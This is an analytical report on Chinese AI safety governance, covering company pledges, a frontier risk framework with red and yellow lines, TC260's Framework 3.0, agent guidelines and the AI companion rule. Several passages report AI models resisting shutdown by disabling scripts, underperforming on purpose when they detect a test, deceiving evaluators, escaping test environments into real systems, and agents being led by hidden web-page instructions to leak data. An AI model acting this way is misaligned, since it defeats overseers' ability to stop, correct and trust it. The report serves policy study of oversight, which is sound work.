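In the text of China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the companies make six promises:

1. Appoint a leader and a specialist team for safety, and manage risks throughout a model's life.
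2. Have experts attack each model in tests before releasing or updating it.
3. Protect training data and users' data.
4. Monitor the security of hardware and software, and prepare for incidents.
5. Tell the public what a model can do, where its limits lie and what risks it carries.
6. Research frontier safety, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

The pledge resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul in May 2024, in which companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks with concrete risk thresholds that would trigger action. The Chinese text is looser because it calls for each company to set its own "realistic" baselines and does not specify what a company must do if a model exceeds them.

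Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the pledge in Seoul. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) hoped in January that more Chinese companies would join at the Paris summit and help build an international consensus, and MiniMax and 01.AI did join. Later that year, AI Frontiers reported that none of the three had fulfilled the pledge. Compliance among companies outside China was also patchy.

CAICT followed up on the domestic pledge by asking the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and test data. It pointed to the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. The answers were published on a public website as summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found the summaries generic and learned little from them about any single company's practices.

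In July 2025 CAICT and its partners issued a revised pledge in CnAISDA's name, with a seventh promise on international cooperation. Five more companies had signed by then, including the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and the phone maker Vivo. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. Concordia AI counted the five as additions to the original 17 signatories, so DeepSeek had probably not withdrawn.

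The sixth promise also changed. Companies now promised to assess how people might abuse AI in "high-risk scenarios", which Concordia AI thought put slightly more weight on frontier safety. But the revised text, which Secrss (2025) reposted from CAICT, no longer mentions uncontrollable elements, agents or robots. The pledge thus lost its only reference to systems that might be hard to control, although CnAISDA had warned of existential risks five months before.

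CAICT said it would put the revised pledge into practice through disclosure, testing and verification. In 2026 it invited companies to register for a new batch of safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. China Daily reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026 mentioned the pledge. But the pledge remains voluntary, and the alliance cannot fine a company that breaks it.

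Outsiders also struggle to tell whether the pledge has changed anything inside a company. In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, which sounds like the first promise. However, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) lists duties that mostly involve finding, cleaning and checking training data, and does not connect the department to the pledge.

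### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. The framework, which is separate from TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, guides developers of general-purpose models through six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the whole process. It is much more specific about when a developer should stop than the companies' pledge is.

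The thresholds come in pairs. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model is approaching it. In *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which set out the idea, models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while more capable ones would need stricter checks. The results put a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
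|---|---|
| Green | Release the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model |
| Red | Suspend development, release or both until the risk is low enough |

The drafters draw the lines by considering where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. Testing abilities alone would not show how the risk depends on who uses the model and where. For example, a model that can find the mistakes in a failed laboratory procedure is useful to a supervised student, but a group trying to grow a pathogen could use it too, especially if anyone can reach the model anonymously.

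The laboratory applied the method to 18 Chinese and foreign models in Shanghai AI Lab (2025), *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The report covers seven risk areas:

- cyber attacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming, such as hiding abilities during a test
- AI research that escapes human control
- self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines without supervision
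- collusion between AI agents

None of the 18 models crossed a red line. Several of these areas concern loss of control, so state-backed researchers were testing for it a year before Xi used the phrase in Shanghai. The researchers also used some of the British institute's software, which supports Singer and colleagues' view that safety ideas can spread between countries without a treaty.

A new version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests in February, and the framework itself has reached version 2.0. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published a companion to the framework for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Z.AI makes such models itself, so a commercial developer has now helped write the guidance. Both the framework and the companion are voluntary.

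*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the red and yellow lines but argues for a wider margin of safety. A company that runs its own model can watch for abuse, block users or withdraw the model. Once it has released the weights, it can do none of this, and other people can strip out the safeguards. The companion therefore advises developers to set more cautious triggers in pre-release tests. It also adds a fourth consideration, which is how well society could withstand the harm.

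Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the companion's list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights increases that risk. They would add it if such evidence appeared. The choice is open to question, since they also stress that a developer cannot take back an open-weight model. Nobody could recall every copy of a model that later proved able to evade human control.

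## The AI Safety Governance Framework and technical standards

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI can advise developers on where the red lines lie, but neither decides which models reach the market. The standards committee TC260 is closer to that decision, because the CAC guides its work and relies on its documents when reviewing AI services. TC260 sets out its view of AI risks in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has updated every September since 2024. The Framework is voluntary, but some of the standards that grew out of it have become binding. Its passages on loss of control would probably have to become binding in the same way, through standards.

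### How Framework 3.0 works

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. According to Xinhua, the drafters included the CAC's data and technology support centre, along with research institutes and companies. Like the earlier versions, Framework 3.0 sorts risks into classes, matches each class with technical measures, and adds wider measures for governments, companies and users.

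| Class of risk | Where it comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment | False output, poisoned training data, models that deceive their testers |
| Application | Mistaken, excessive or malicious use of AI | Agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure people, automated cyber attacks |
| Secondary | AI's wider effects on society | Disruption to social structures, the environment and ethics; AI escaping human control |

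The framework lists 17 risks in the inherent class. Most are technical, but one concerns "individual countries" that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. The framework therefore puts a chip embargo in the same class of *anquan* risk as a model that deceives its testers. TC260 is more even-handed about safety mechanisms, and identifies weaknesses in those of both closed and open-weight models. The maker of a closed model designs its safety mechanisms alone, so outsiders struggle to audit them. With an open-weight model, other people can weaken or remove them, and the maker cannot update every copy.

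The AI Safety Governance Framework sets out five principles before its list of risks. The introduction to them makes promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority", and preventing risk the "starting point" and goal of the work. The first principle favours regulatory "sandboxes", supervised trials that leave companies room to make and correct mistakes. But the framework limits this tolerance. It calls for prompt action on risks to "human survival and development", and for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI.

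Appendix 1 sets out principles for grading risks, mainly by the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The grade should determine how strong the countermeasures are. An agent that recommends restaurants to a few hundred people would rank low on all three factors, while one that helps run a national power grid would rank high on setting and scale even if it were not very intelligent. Sheehan and Singer found the grading system in the second Framework "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expected each industry's regulators to adapt it.

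This way of grading suits products better than frontier models. A model still in the laboratory has no users and no setting, so it could get a high grade only for its intelligence. Yet the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, when one of them had not yet been released. The Shanghai laboratory's red and yellow lines address the risk from unreleased models more directly, because they cover a model's dangerous abilities.

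The technical measures follow the three classes of risk. In the second Framework, for example, TC260 told developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. China Central Television (2026) reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* that the third version promotes safety testing, the recognition of AI-generated content and the ability to trace what a system has done. A company should be able to notice a problem, find its cause and deal with it.

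The governance measures are directed mostly at the state. They cover the overall design of the rules, the capacity to govern AI, sandboxes, safety management and international consensus. A separate set of guidelines is for people who develop models and those who deploy, operate or use applications.

Agents get the most new attention. TC260 describes four ways in which they can fail:

- They misuse identities or permissions, for example by acting with stolen credentials.
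- They misread what a user wants, or an attacker diverts them to another goal.
- They call on a tool or plug-in that someone has tampered with.
- They act on memories that are distorted or that an attacker has tampered with, or they let an attacker steal what they remember.

Appendix 2 is a risk management framework for agents alone. It runs to about nine pages in Chinese, roughly three times the length of the appendix on grading. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) excerpted an interview in which Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the emphasis on agents. Wen said that large models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so their online actions now have effects in the physical world.

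### Loss of control in the three versions

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The framework treated loss of control as a remote possibility. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* summarises the danger as AI "developing self-awareness beyond human control" in extreme scenarios, and groups it with job losses, students' overreliance on AI and the electricity use of data centres. It would be hard to derive a test from a warning about self-awareness, and the countermeasures were general. Geopolitechs likens the document to a declaration.

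The second version, published in September 2025, gave more practical guidance. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies the finer classification of risks and the new grading principles as the main changes. TC260 also added an appendix on trustworthy AI, which listed loss of control first. Developers were to build in human control at critical stages so that people kept the final decision. For "extreme situations", TC260 suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" to halt a system immediately. It also wanted developers to be able to roll a model back to an earlier version.

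Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. A stop button helps only if the AI system does not interfere with it, and by 2026 TC260 was describing systems that interfered with theirs.

In Framework 3.0, loss of control is still among the secondary risks, but a version of it is also among the inherent ones, under the heading "behaviour deviates from expectations". To finish a task, TC260 writes, a model may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get round its safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. The drafters add three cases from industry reports:

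1. Some models that received an order to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on working.
2. Some noticed that they were in a test and performed worse on purpose, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation.
3. Some used flaws in the test environment to escape it and break into real systems outside, in order to raise their scores.

The third case closely resembles the OpenAI incident of July 2026, though TC260 does not name any company. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and the results of safety tests harder to trust. It also discusses the problem under cyber attacks, where an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack another system to complete it.

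The new entry matters because it describes a defect, which a regulator can require a developer to test for and fix. Doing the same for a speculative effect on society is far harder. The change also removes the need to settle whether AI could become self-aware, since a model that disables its shutdown script is a problem either way.

In the Chinese preface's warning about self-improving AI, TC260 writes that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend" and leaves open only whether that trend will outrun human control. The summary published with Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, softens this to say that AI "may show" the trend.

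The advice to companies goes beyond an emergency stop to include building safety requirements into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal, according to China Central Television. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the institutes behind the new version, described testing that changes with the technology and combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. The spot checks would matter most for loss of control, because a company has reason to overlook bad behaviour in a model it is about to launch. Regulators would need a binding rule to carry them out if a company refused to cooperate.

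### What the drafters took from Xi's speech

Several phrases from Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July reappeared in the Framework two months later.

| Xi's speech | Framework 3.0, translated from the Chinese |
|---|---|
| "strengthen risk-awareness" and keep AI secure and controllable | A guiding principle of strengthening risk awareness and ensuring that AI is safe and controllable |
| "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" | Systems of laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response |
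| AI "always under human control" | AI always under human control |
| Measures to "forestall loss of control" | "Preventing loss of control", in the title of the fifth principle |

TC260 also made Xi's language more specific. Xi had not explained what he meant by loss of control, but under the fifth principle, TC260 lists "loss of control over agents' behaviour" as a prominent risk to prevent. This shows how the officials and experts who write China's standards have interpreted the phrase, though it does not prove what Xi had in mind.

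The borrowing probably went in both directions. Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which are also the English names of two of the Framework's three classes. TC260 had been writing about inherent risks since 2024, so Xi's speechwriters may well have taken the terms from it. Rebecca Arcesati suggested that the distinction might show Xi was worried about flaws in the models themselves. It is weaker evidence of that if the terms came from TC260, because the Framework's "inherent" risks also include badly labelled data and interrupted chip supplies.

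### How a voluntary text becomes an obligation

Wen told China Central Television that the Framework is not mandatory but could serve regulators as a ruler for measuring companies, according to *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A regulator still could not fine a company for falling short of it. For that, the contents have to move into other documents, usually in these steps:

1. TC260 identifies a risk in the Framework and suggests countermeasures.
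2. It publishes a technical document or practice guide with more detailed instructions.
3. Its experts develop the instructions into a recommended national standard.
4. A regulator uses the document or the standard to judge whether a service may launch.
5. If the state wants a uniform duty, agencies issue a rule and the standards authorities issue a mandatory standard to go with it.

The order can vary, and many subjects never reach the fifth step. A regulator may start using a technical document before it becomes a standard. Industry groups can also write their own standards first. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told China Central Television that these standards could later become industry or national ones.

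Companies help draft technical standards from early on. TC260's January 2026 draft practice guide on the safe use of AI (*人工智能应用安全指引 总则*) lists Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Ant, Xiaomi and two large state banks among the organisations that drafted it. Their involvement brings practical knowledge to the drafting and makes it more likely that companies can comply. It also gives companies a chance to keep out requirements they dislike.

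The fourth step made the security requirements for generative AI obligatory in practice. Providers largely followed TC260's 2024 technical document in their self-assessments even before it became a recommended national standard in 2025. In theory a company could show in some other way that its service was safe, but it would have to convince the CAC, which reviews the services and also guides TC260's work.

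These requirements also show that a frontier risk can get into a technical document without becoming any more binding. TC260 included self-replication in the 2024 document, for instance, but gave no test for it. A reviewer can count a company's test questions to confirm that it has the required 2,000, but cannot easily check whether it has watched for self-replication.

Labelling reached the fifth step. In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the first Framework, and by September the labelling rule and its mandatory standard were in force. The standard covers visible labels and labels hidden in a file's data. A mandatory standard makes sense here because a platform can reliably detect hidden labels only if every provider writes them in the same way.

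A test for loss of control could follow the same path. TC260 might, for example, require developers to give a model a long task, order it to stop halfway, and check whether it interferes with the shutdown. A practice guide could describe the test, a recommended standard could set the pass mark, and the CAC could ask for the result when a company registers its service. None of these steps would require a comprehensive AI law. A mandatory standard would also be possible, since Chinese law allows such standards for protecting life, property and national security.

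Testing would be the hard part. Testers can simply check a file for a label, but a model might obey the shutdown order only because it had recognised the test. TC260's second case describes models that behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated. A pass would therefore be weak evidence of safety unless the testers could make the task look real or examine the model's internal workings.

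### TC260's working group on AI safety

On 20 March 2026, TC260 set up WG9, a working group for AI safety. A group that also handled quantum computing and other new technologies had previously done most of this work. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The four vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency team CNCERT, the MIIT think tank CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for evaluating information security.

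Zhou's appointment gives a public advocate of frontier safety a leading part in writing national standards. At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou asked the members to anticipate frontier risks and explore whether countries could recognise one another's test results. Concordia AI has since joined the group, as it announced in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The thresholds that the laboratory and Concordia AI wrote together could now enter official standards, though no public document shows that WG9 has taken them up.

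The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more conventional:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- the security of human-like services, such as AI companions
- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

None of the six specifically addresses weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. Work on agents and guardrails could cover both, and a grading standard could impose stricter demands on the most capable models. But the grading item is about applications, so it is less likely to identify a dangerous model before anyone uses it. Ten days after the second Framework came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a grading standard, so this work was already under way when WG9 began.

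The group is also supposed to propose a structured system of AI safety standards. This probably means a new version of the January 2025 plan, which TC260 had still not updated by spring 2026, half a year after the second Framework came out. Concordia AI called the release of a new plan the main sign to watch. If that plan listed a standard on frontier risks, with a drafting team and a date, it would be better evidence of intent than another paragraph in the Framework.

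WG9 could reuse some existing tests. In February 2026 CAICT, where WG9 vice-chair Wei Kai works, released a second version of its AI Safety Benchmark with new tests for deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. The first results published that year covered only agents on personal devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests planned for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks.

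### The agent report and the OpenClaw warnings

TC260 also published a 90-page report on the safety of AI agents in the spring of 2026. Its researchers divided an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and found 11 threats across the four. According to AI Safety in China, the report is mostly about near-term problems, such as leaked data, tools used without permission and failures that spread from one system to the next. Two of the recommended countermeasures, limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms that let people intervene, would also help against loss of control.

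The researchers proposed eight new standards, six of them for the following one or two years. The first is a basic security framework for agents. Others would cover testing, connections between agents, cooperation among several agents and the grading of agent applications. A rule on loss of control would most likely appear in these standards, because a standard for testing agents could include the shutdown and deception cases that TC260 described in September.

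OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China early in the year, had made the subject urgent. In February an MIIT database of software flaws carried a warning about security risks in some versions. In March CNCERT warned that attackers could hide instructions in web pages to make OpenClaw leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", whose title passed a million views on the social network RedNote. TC260 drafted a practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing the software.

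The OpenClaw guide reached the second step within weeks of the first warnings, so the standards system can react quickly to a danger already affecting users. But the guide covered data leaks and bad plug-ins and did not cover agents that resist their operators. According to an earlier issue of AI Safety in China, a major standards body's guidelines for responding to AI emergencies have a similar gap. They set up procedures but mention frontier risks only briefly.

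### The government guidelines on agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued guidelines on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes an English translation. The guidelines carry more weight than TC260's report because they come from ministries with real authority, but they are a policy document that mainly directs officials and encourages companies. Any filing, testing or product recall has to follow existing laws, regulations and standards.

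The most useful idea is to divide an agent's decisions into three kinds: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. A company might let its agent sort emails freely, require it to ask before sending one, and forbid it to sign contracts. Users must always be able to know what an agent is doing and have the final say. The ministries also want developers to build tools that detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and to keep verifiable records of what agents do in important settings.

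The guidelines set stricter controls on agents in sensitive sectors and key industries, where the CAC and other regulators decide which uses to permit and can require filing, testing and recalls. For entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and self-regulation. The ministries support mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security, but do not propose one for the most capable models.

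This division makes sense for ordinary accidents, since a mistake by a medical agent is usually worse than one by an agent that formats spreadsheets. It works less well for frontier risks. A highly capable coding agent in an office would fall under the lighter rules, although it might be better at breaking into computers than any medical agent.

The guidelines list "loss of operational control" as a technical risk, alongside others such as data poisoning and privacy leaks. Geopolitechs notes that catastrophic risk is not central to the document, and says many Chinese experts would explain this by arguing that scenarios of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions. These experts think that in reality people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access and shut it down.

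That argument assumes that models can't get around the limits. Four months later, TC260 cited models that had disabled their shutdown scripts and broken out of isolated test environments. Spending caps and access controls would still make an escape harder and limit the damage, so the experts' point has some merit. But regulators who rely on such limits need a way to check that they work against the most capable models, and the May guidelines only propose research into agent security testing.

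## What existing regulations require, and how the rule on AI companions was made

The May 2026 guidelines on agents leave filing, testing and recalls to existing rules, most of which come from the CAC. Those rules give regulators strong control over any chatbot about to reach the Chinese public, but much less over a model that a company keeps to itself or releases for download. The newest rule, on AI companions, went from draft to binding in under seven months, and the changes to the draft show which duties the government was willing to impose on companies.

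### The rules in force

The CAC has regulated AI one type of service at a time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the newest rule adds to the earlier ones without replacing them, so a single app may have to comply with several.

| Rule | In force | What it covers | Main duties for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation rule | March 2022 | Online services that use algorithms to choose what people see | File the algorithm with the CAC and be open about its use |
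| Deep synthesis rule | January 2023 | Services that create or alter text, images, sound or video with AI | Label the output and verify users' identities |
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Services that generate content for the public in China | Assess security, file with the CAC, control training data and output |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | January 2026 | The state's own work on AI | None |
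| Ethics review measures | Spring 2026 | AI research and development that may raise ethical risks | Have an ethics committee review projects before they go ahead |
| AI companion rule | July 2026 | Services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction | Limit dependence, protect minors, respond to users in crisis |

The generative AI measures, which the CAC issued with six other agencies in July 2023, are the most important for chatbots. Article 4 bans many kinds of output, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and requires providers to take steps against discrimination. In an official Q&A about the measures, the government listed the problems it had in mind: false information, violations of personal data rights, weak data security and bias.

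Only one provision in the table, Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, is in a statute. The NPC Standing Committee added it when amending the law in October 2025, after some committee members, local governments and members of the public asked for the law to address AI, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025). Under Article 20, the state supports AI research and computing power, improves ethical norms and "strengthens risk monitoring, assessment, and security supervision", in the translation carried by the legal publisher Chambers. These are all tasks for the state, and the article places no obligations on companies.

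The same amendment raised fines for cybersecurity violations, as Library of Congress' *China* (2026) notes. Lusheng Law Firm puts the new maximum at 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), a hundred times the usual cap on fines that a ministry can create by itself. A developer would face such a fine only for breaching the law's other duties.

Article 20 may prove more useful as a legal basis, which any new duty in a departmental rule must have. A ministry that wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities could now cite a statute that mentions assessing AI risks. It is uncertain whether such a general clause could support an expensive new duty.

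Of the existing regulations, the ethics review measures apply most directly to research. MIIT and nine other departments adopted them on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), and published them in early April. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review projects before work proceeds, though they may pay an outside service centre for the reviews. The draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but AI Safety in China points out that the departments later deleted this phrase. Reviewers should focus on human well-being, fairness, and whether the technology is controllable and trustworthy, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

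Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts, as the trade newspaper China Electronics News explains:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise people or steer public opinion
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

A large chatbot model would probably need this second review because it could influence public opinion, so officials could have a say while the model was still in development. The experts must reply within 30 days, and follow-up reviews should normally take place at least every six months. But the experts' task is to check whether the committee's opinion follows the rules and is reasonable, which they could do without anyone outside the company testing the model.

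In May MIIT began piloting the ethics reviews in provinces that host national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the risks that prompted the pilot. Reviewers will probably start with those, although the term "controllable" could cover much more.

### A chatbot's route to the public

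Article 17 of the generative AI measures requires a security assessment and a filing from services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company in China that wants to offer its own chatbot to the whole country would almost certainly have to complete both.

The company carries out the assessment itself, checking its training data and the model's answers largely against the recommended standard, which lists 31 risks. According to the summary in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the company must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects people's rights, and is transparent and reliable enough. The standard sets numerical pass marks for some of the tests.

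Next, the company files with the CAC. Filing works much like a licence because the chatbot cannot launch without passing. Many models pass. In a report covering 2025, the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality counted 137 large models that had completed filing in that city alone.

Once the chatbot is running, the company has to label AI-generated content, moderate the model's output and deal with complaints. Regulators intervene through campaigns and summonses. In April 2025 the CAC began a campaign against AI misuse, whose targets included tools for "undressing" people in photographs, Huanqiu reported. Two months later, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of Dreamland AI, a popular companion chatbot, over vulgar content. MLex's *China AI chatbot operator summoned by Shanghai regulator over content moderation failures* (2025) reports that the regulator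 told the operator to fix its moderation immediately.

If the company breaks the measures, regulators apply the penalties in existing laws and regulations. If those provide none, regulators can issue a warning and order corrections, or suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The CAC's draft of April 2023 also included fines and the power to end a service altogether, but the final version omitted both, as PwC's commentary on the measures notes. For a popular chatbot, even a short suspension would probably cost more than the fines that ministries can set.

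### What the rules miss

Article 2 of the generative AI measures exempts organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore use a powerful model to write its own software or run its own research without filing anything. The measures would not require a Chinese laboratory to assess an unreleased model before repeating OpenAI's July 2026 test on it. The ethics review measures partly close this gap because they also cover development, but Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) describes self-review by institutions as the core of that system.

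The filing process mostly assesses what a model says to ordinary users. It includes no concrete test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to grow a pathogen, hacking without human direction or resisting shutdown. A model could give acceptable answers to every question about politics and discrimination and still be able to plan an attack on a power grid. Ng observed that the first draft of the national standard, in May 2024, did not even specify the long-term risks that TC260 had mentioned in its technical document three months earlier.

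Some Chinese organisations run such tests even though the filing rules did not make them a condition for launching a model. For a report in November 2025, MIIT's think tank CAICT evaluated 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two of them high risk. One concern was how often people with no expertise could get complete attack code from them. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and offensive hacking without publishing the results. Zhang and colleagues mention both cases.

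Open-weight models escape these requirements for another reason, which is that the generative AI measures regulate services, and a file of model weights on a download site is not obviously a service. A developer that also runs a public chatbot on the model has to file the chatbot, but it assesses a version with the safeguards in place. The measures do not require it to find out what the model can do after someone removes them, or to get approval before uploading the weights. A developer that offers no service in China might not have to file anything.

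### Whether filing could cover frontier risks without a new law

Ng's proposal would add a bioweapons check to the existing self-assessment. Zhang and colleagues accept that the current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, but they also argue that regulators could extend the rules' pre-launch assessments, continuous monitoring and numerical pass marks to catastrophic risks.

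The argument is sound for public chatbots. The generative AI measures leave the details of the assessment to other official documents, so the CAC could add a test by updating a standard. Companies already know how to prepare filings, and the CAC can delay a launch until it is satisfied with the results.

In practice, though, the CAC would need biologists to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work, whereas an official can recognise a forbidden political statement by reading it. The CAC also could not circulate test questions on biology as freely as it does those on politics. It would probably have to rely on specialised laboratories, as it already relies on TC260 for standards.

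The argument is much weaker for models that are not offered to the public. Article 17 covers services that might sway public opinion, even harmless ones, but excludes some that are far more dangerous. A model that helps a few drug companies design proteins would probably not trigger it, even if the model could provide dangerous information about viruses. The assessment also comes just before launch, when the developer may already have been using the model internally for months.

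To close those gaps, the agencies would have to rewrite the scope of the measures. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law might support a modest new duty, but a law that named the duty would be a safer basis. The government could therefore begin testing public chatbots for frontier risks now, but extending the tests to internal and downloadable models would be much harder.

### Why the CAC acted on AI companions

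AI companions are chatbots that play a friend, lover or relative, often over months or years. An American case did the most to alarm Chinese policy circles. After a teenager in Florida died by suicide, his mother sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that an AI character had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Singer and Sheehan (2026) write in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that China had no incident as well known, but that experts there frequently cited the Character.AI case. Singer and Sheehan say this attention led TC260 to include addiction to human-like AI in its second Framework, in September 2025.

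Children's use of AI companions also caused concern within China. In December 2025, Zhoushan Evening News' *一部手机就能解放父母”？“AI带娃”靠谱吗？* (2025), an article about leaving childcare to AI, described a four-year-old who had used an AI companion for three months and no longer wanted to go to kindergarten, because AI was "much more fun" than the other children. The child's mother, surnamed Zhao, deleted the app. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, cited in Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), over 20% tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and about as many preferred talking only to AI over talking to people. OECD's *AI Chat Apps Expose Minors to Inappropriate Content in China* (2026), an entry in an incident database, describes companion apps that showed minors sexual and violent material despite the apps' age limits.

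The government also wanted the industry to grow. The State Council's 2025 "AI+" plan had called for faster development of companion AI. Li Qiangzhi of CAICT quoted the plan in an official commentary on the draft rule and named three risks to control: leaks of intimate data, emotional dependence that leads people to withdraw from others, and harm to vulnerable users. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarises the commentary.

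When regulators wrote the companion rule, China already restricted how long minors could play video games and required mobile internet providers to offer a "minor mode". Singer and Sheehan describe the rule as the first use of these anti-addiction tools on AI. The earlier generative AI measures contained only a vague call to prevent addiction, which nobody followed up.

### The draft and the objections to it

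The CAC published the draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments by email and post until 25 January 2026. The draft had four main weaknesses, which lawyers, scholars and commentators discussed publicly.

The draft's most burdensome provision for companies would have required providers to get each user's separate consent before training a model on that user's conversations. According to Geopolitechs, nearly all consumer AI products in China trained on conversations by default and let users opt out. It expected that companies would get hardly any of this data under the draft.

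The scope was also unclear. The draft covered AI that imitates human personality and engages in "emotional interaction", which almost any chatbot can do if a user is upset. Lawyers at Han Kun thought the term might need further definition. Hong Yanqing, the law professor who had welcomed Framework 2.0's treatment of extreme risks, proposed that a conversation should count if it met at least two of three criteria: the AI actively recognises emotions, it changes its answers based on what it recognises, and it replies in a structured, empathetic style.

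Another provision required a human to take over the conversation when a user brought up suicide. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, warned that a stranger suddenly joining what had seemed a private conversation could make matters worse.

The draft's rules for teenagers raised a different problem, because parents could ask a provider to delete their child's chat history. Geopolitechs gave the hypothetical example of a 16-year-old who confides in a virtual companion for years, then loses the whole record because a parent sends an email.

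### What changed in the final text

On 10 April 2026 the CAC issued the final rule together with the NDRC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. It took effect on 15 July.

| Subject | Draft | Final rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: any emotional interaction with human-like AI | Art. 2: continuing emotional interaction only; exempts customer service, question answering, work, study and research tools that do not involve it | Softer |
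| Stages covered | Art. 9: safety requirements start with design | Art. 10: they start with deployment | Softer |
| Users in crisis | Art. 11: a human takes over if a user raises suicide | Art. 13: the provider offers help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Softer |
| Training on conversations | Art. 15: separate consent for all of them | Art. 16: separate consent only for sensitive personal information | Softer |
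| Older users | Art. 13: no imitation of their relatives | Art. 15: guidance and risk warnings | Softer |
| Long sessions | Art. 17: after two hours, a reminder to take a break | Art. 18: every two hours, a reminder to watch the time | Softer |
| Serious hazards | Art. 23: restrict the user concerned, keep records and report to the authorities | Art. 24: restrict or suspend a hazardous service and keep records | Wider, but no report |
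| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Art. 12: guardian's consent | Art. 14: banned | Stricter |
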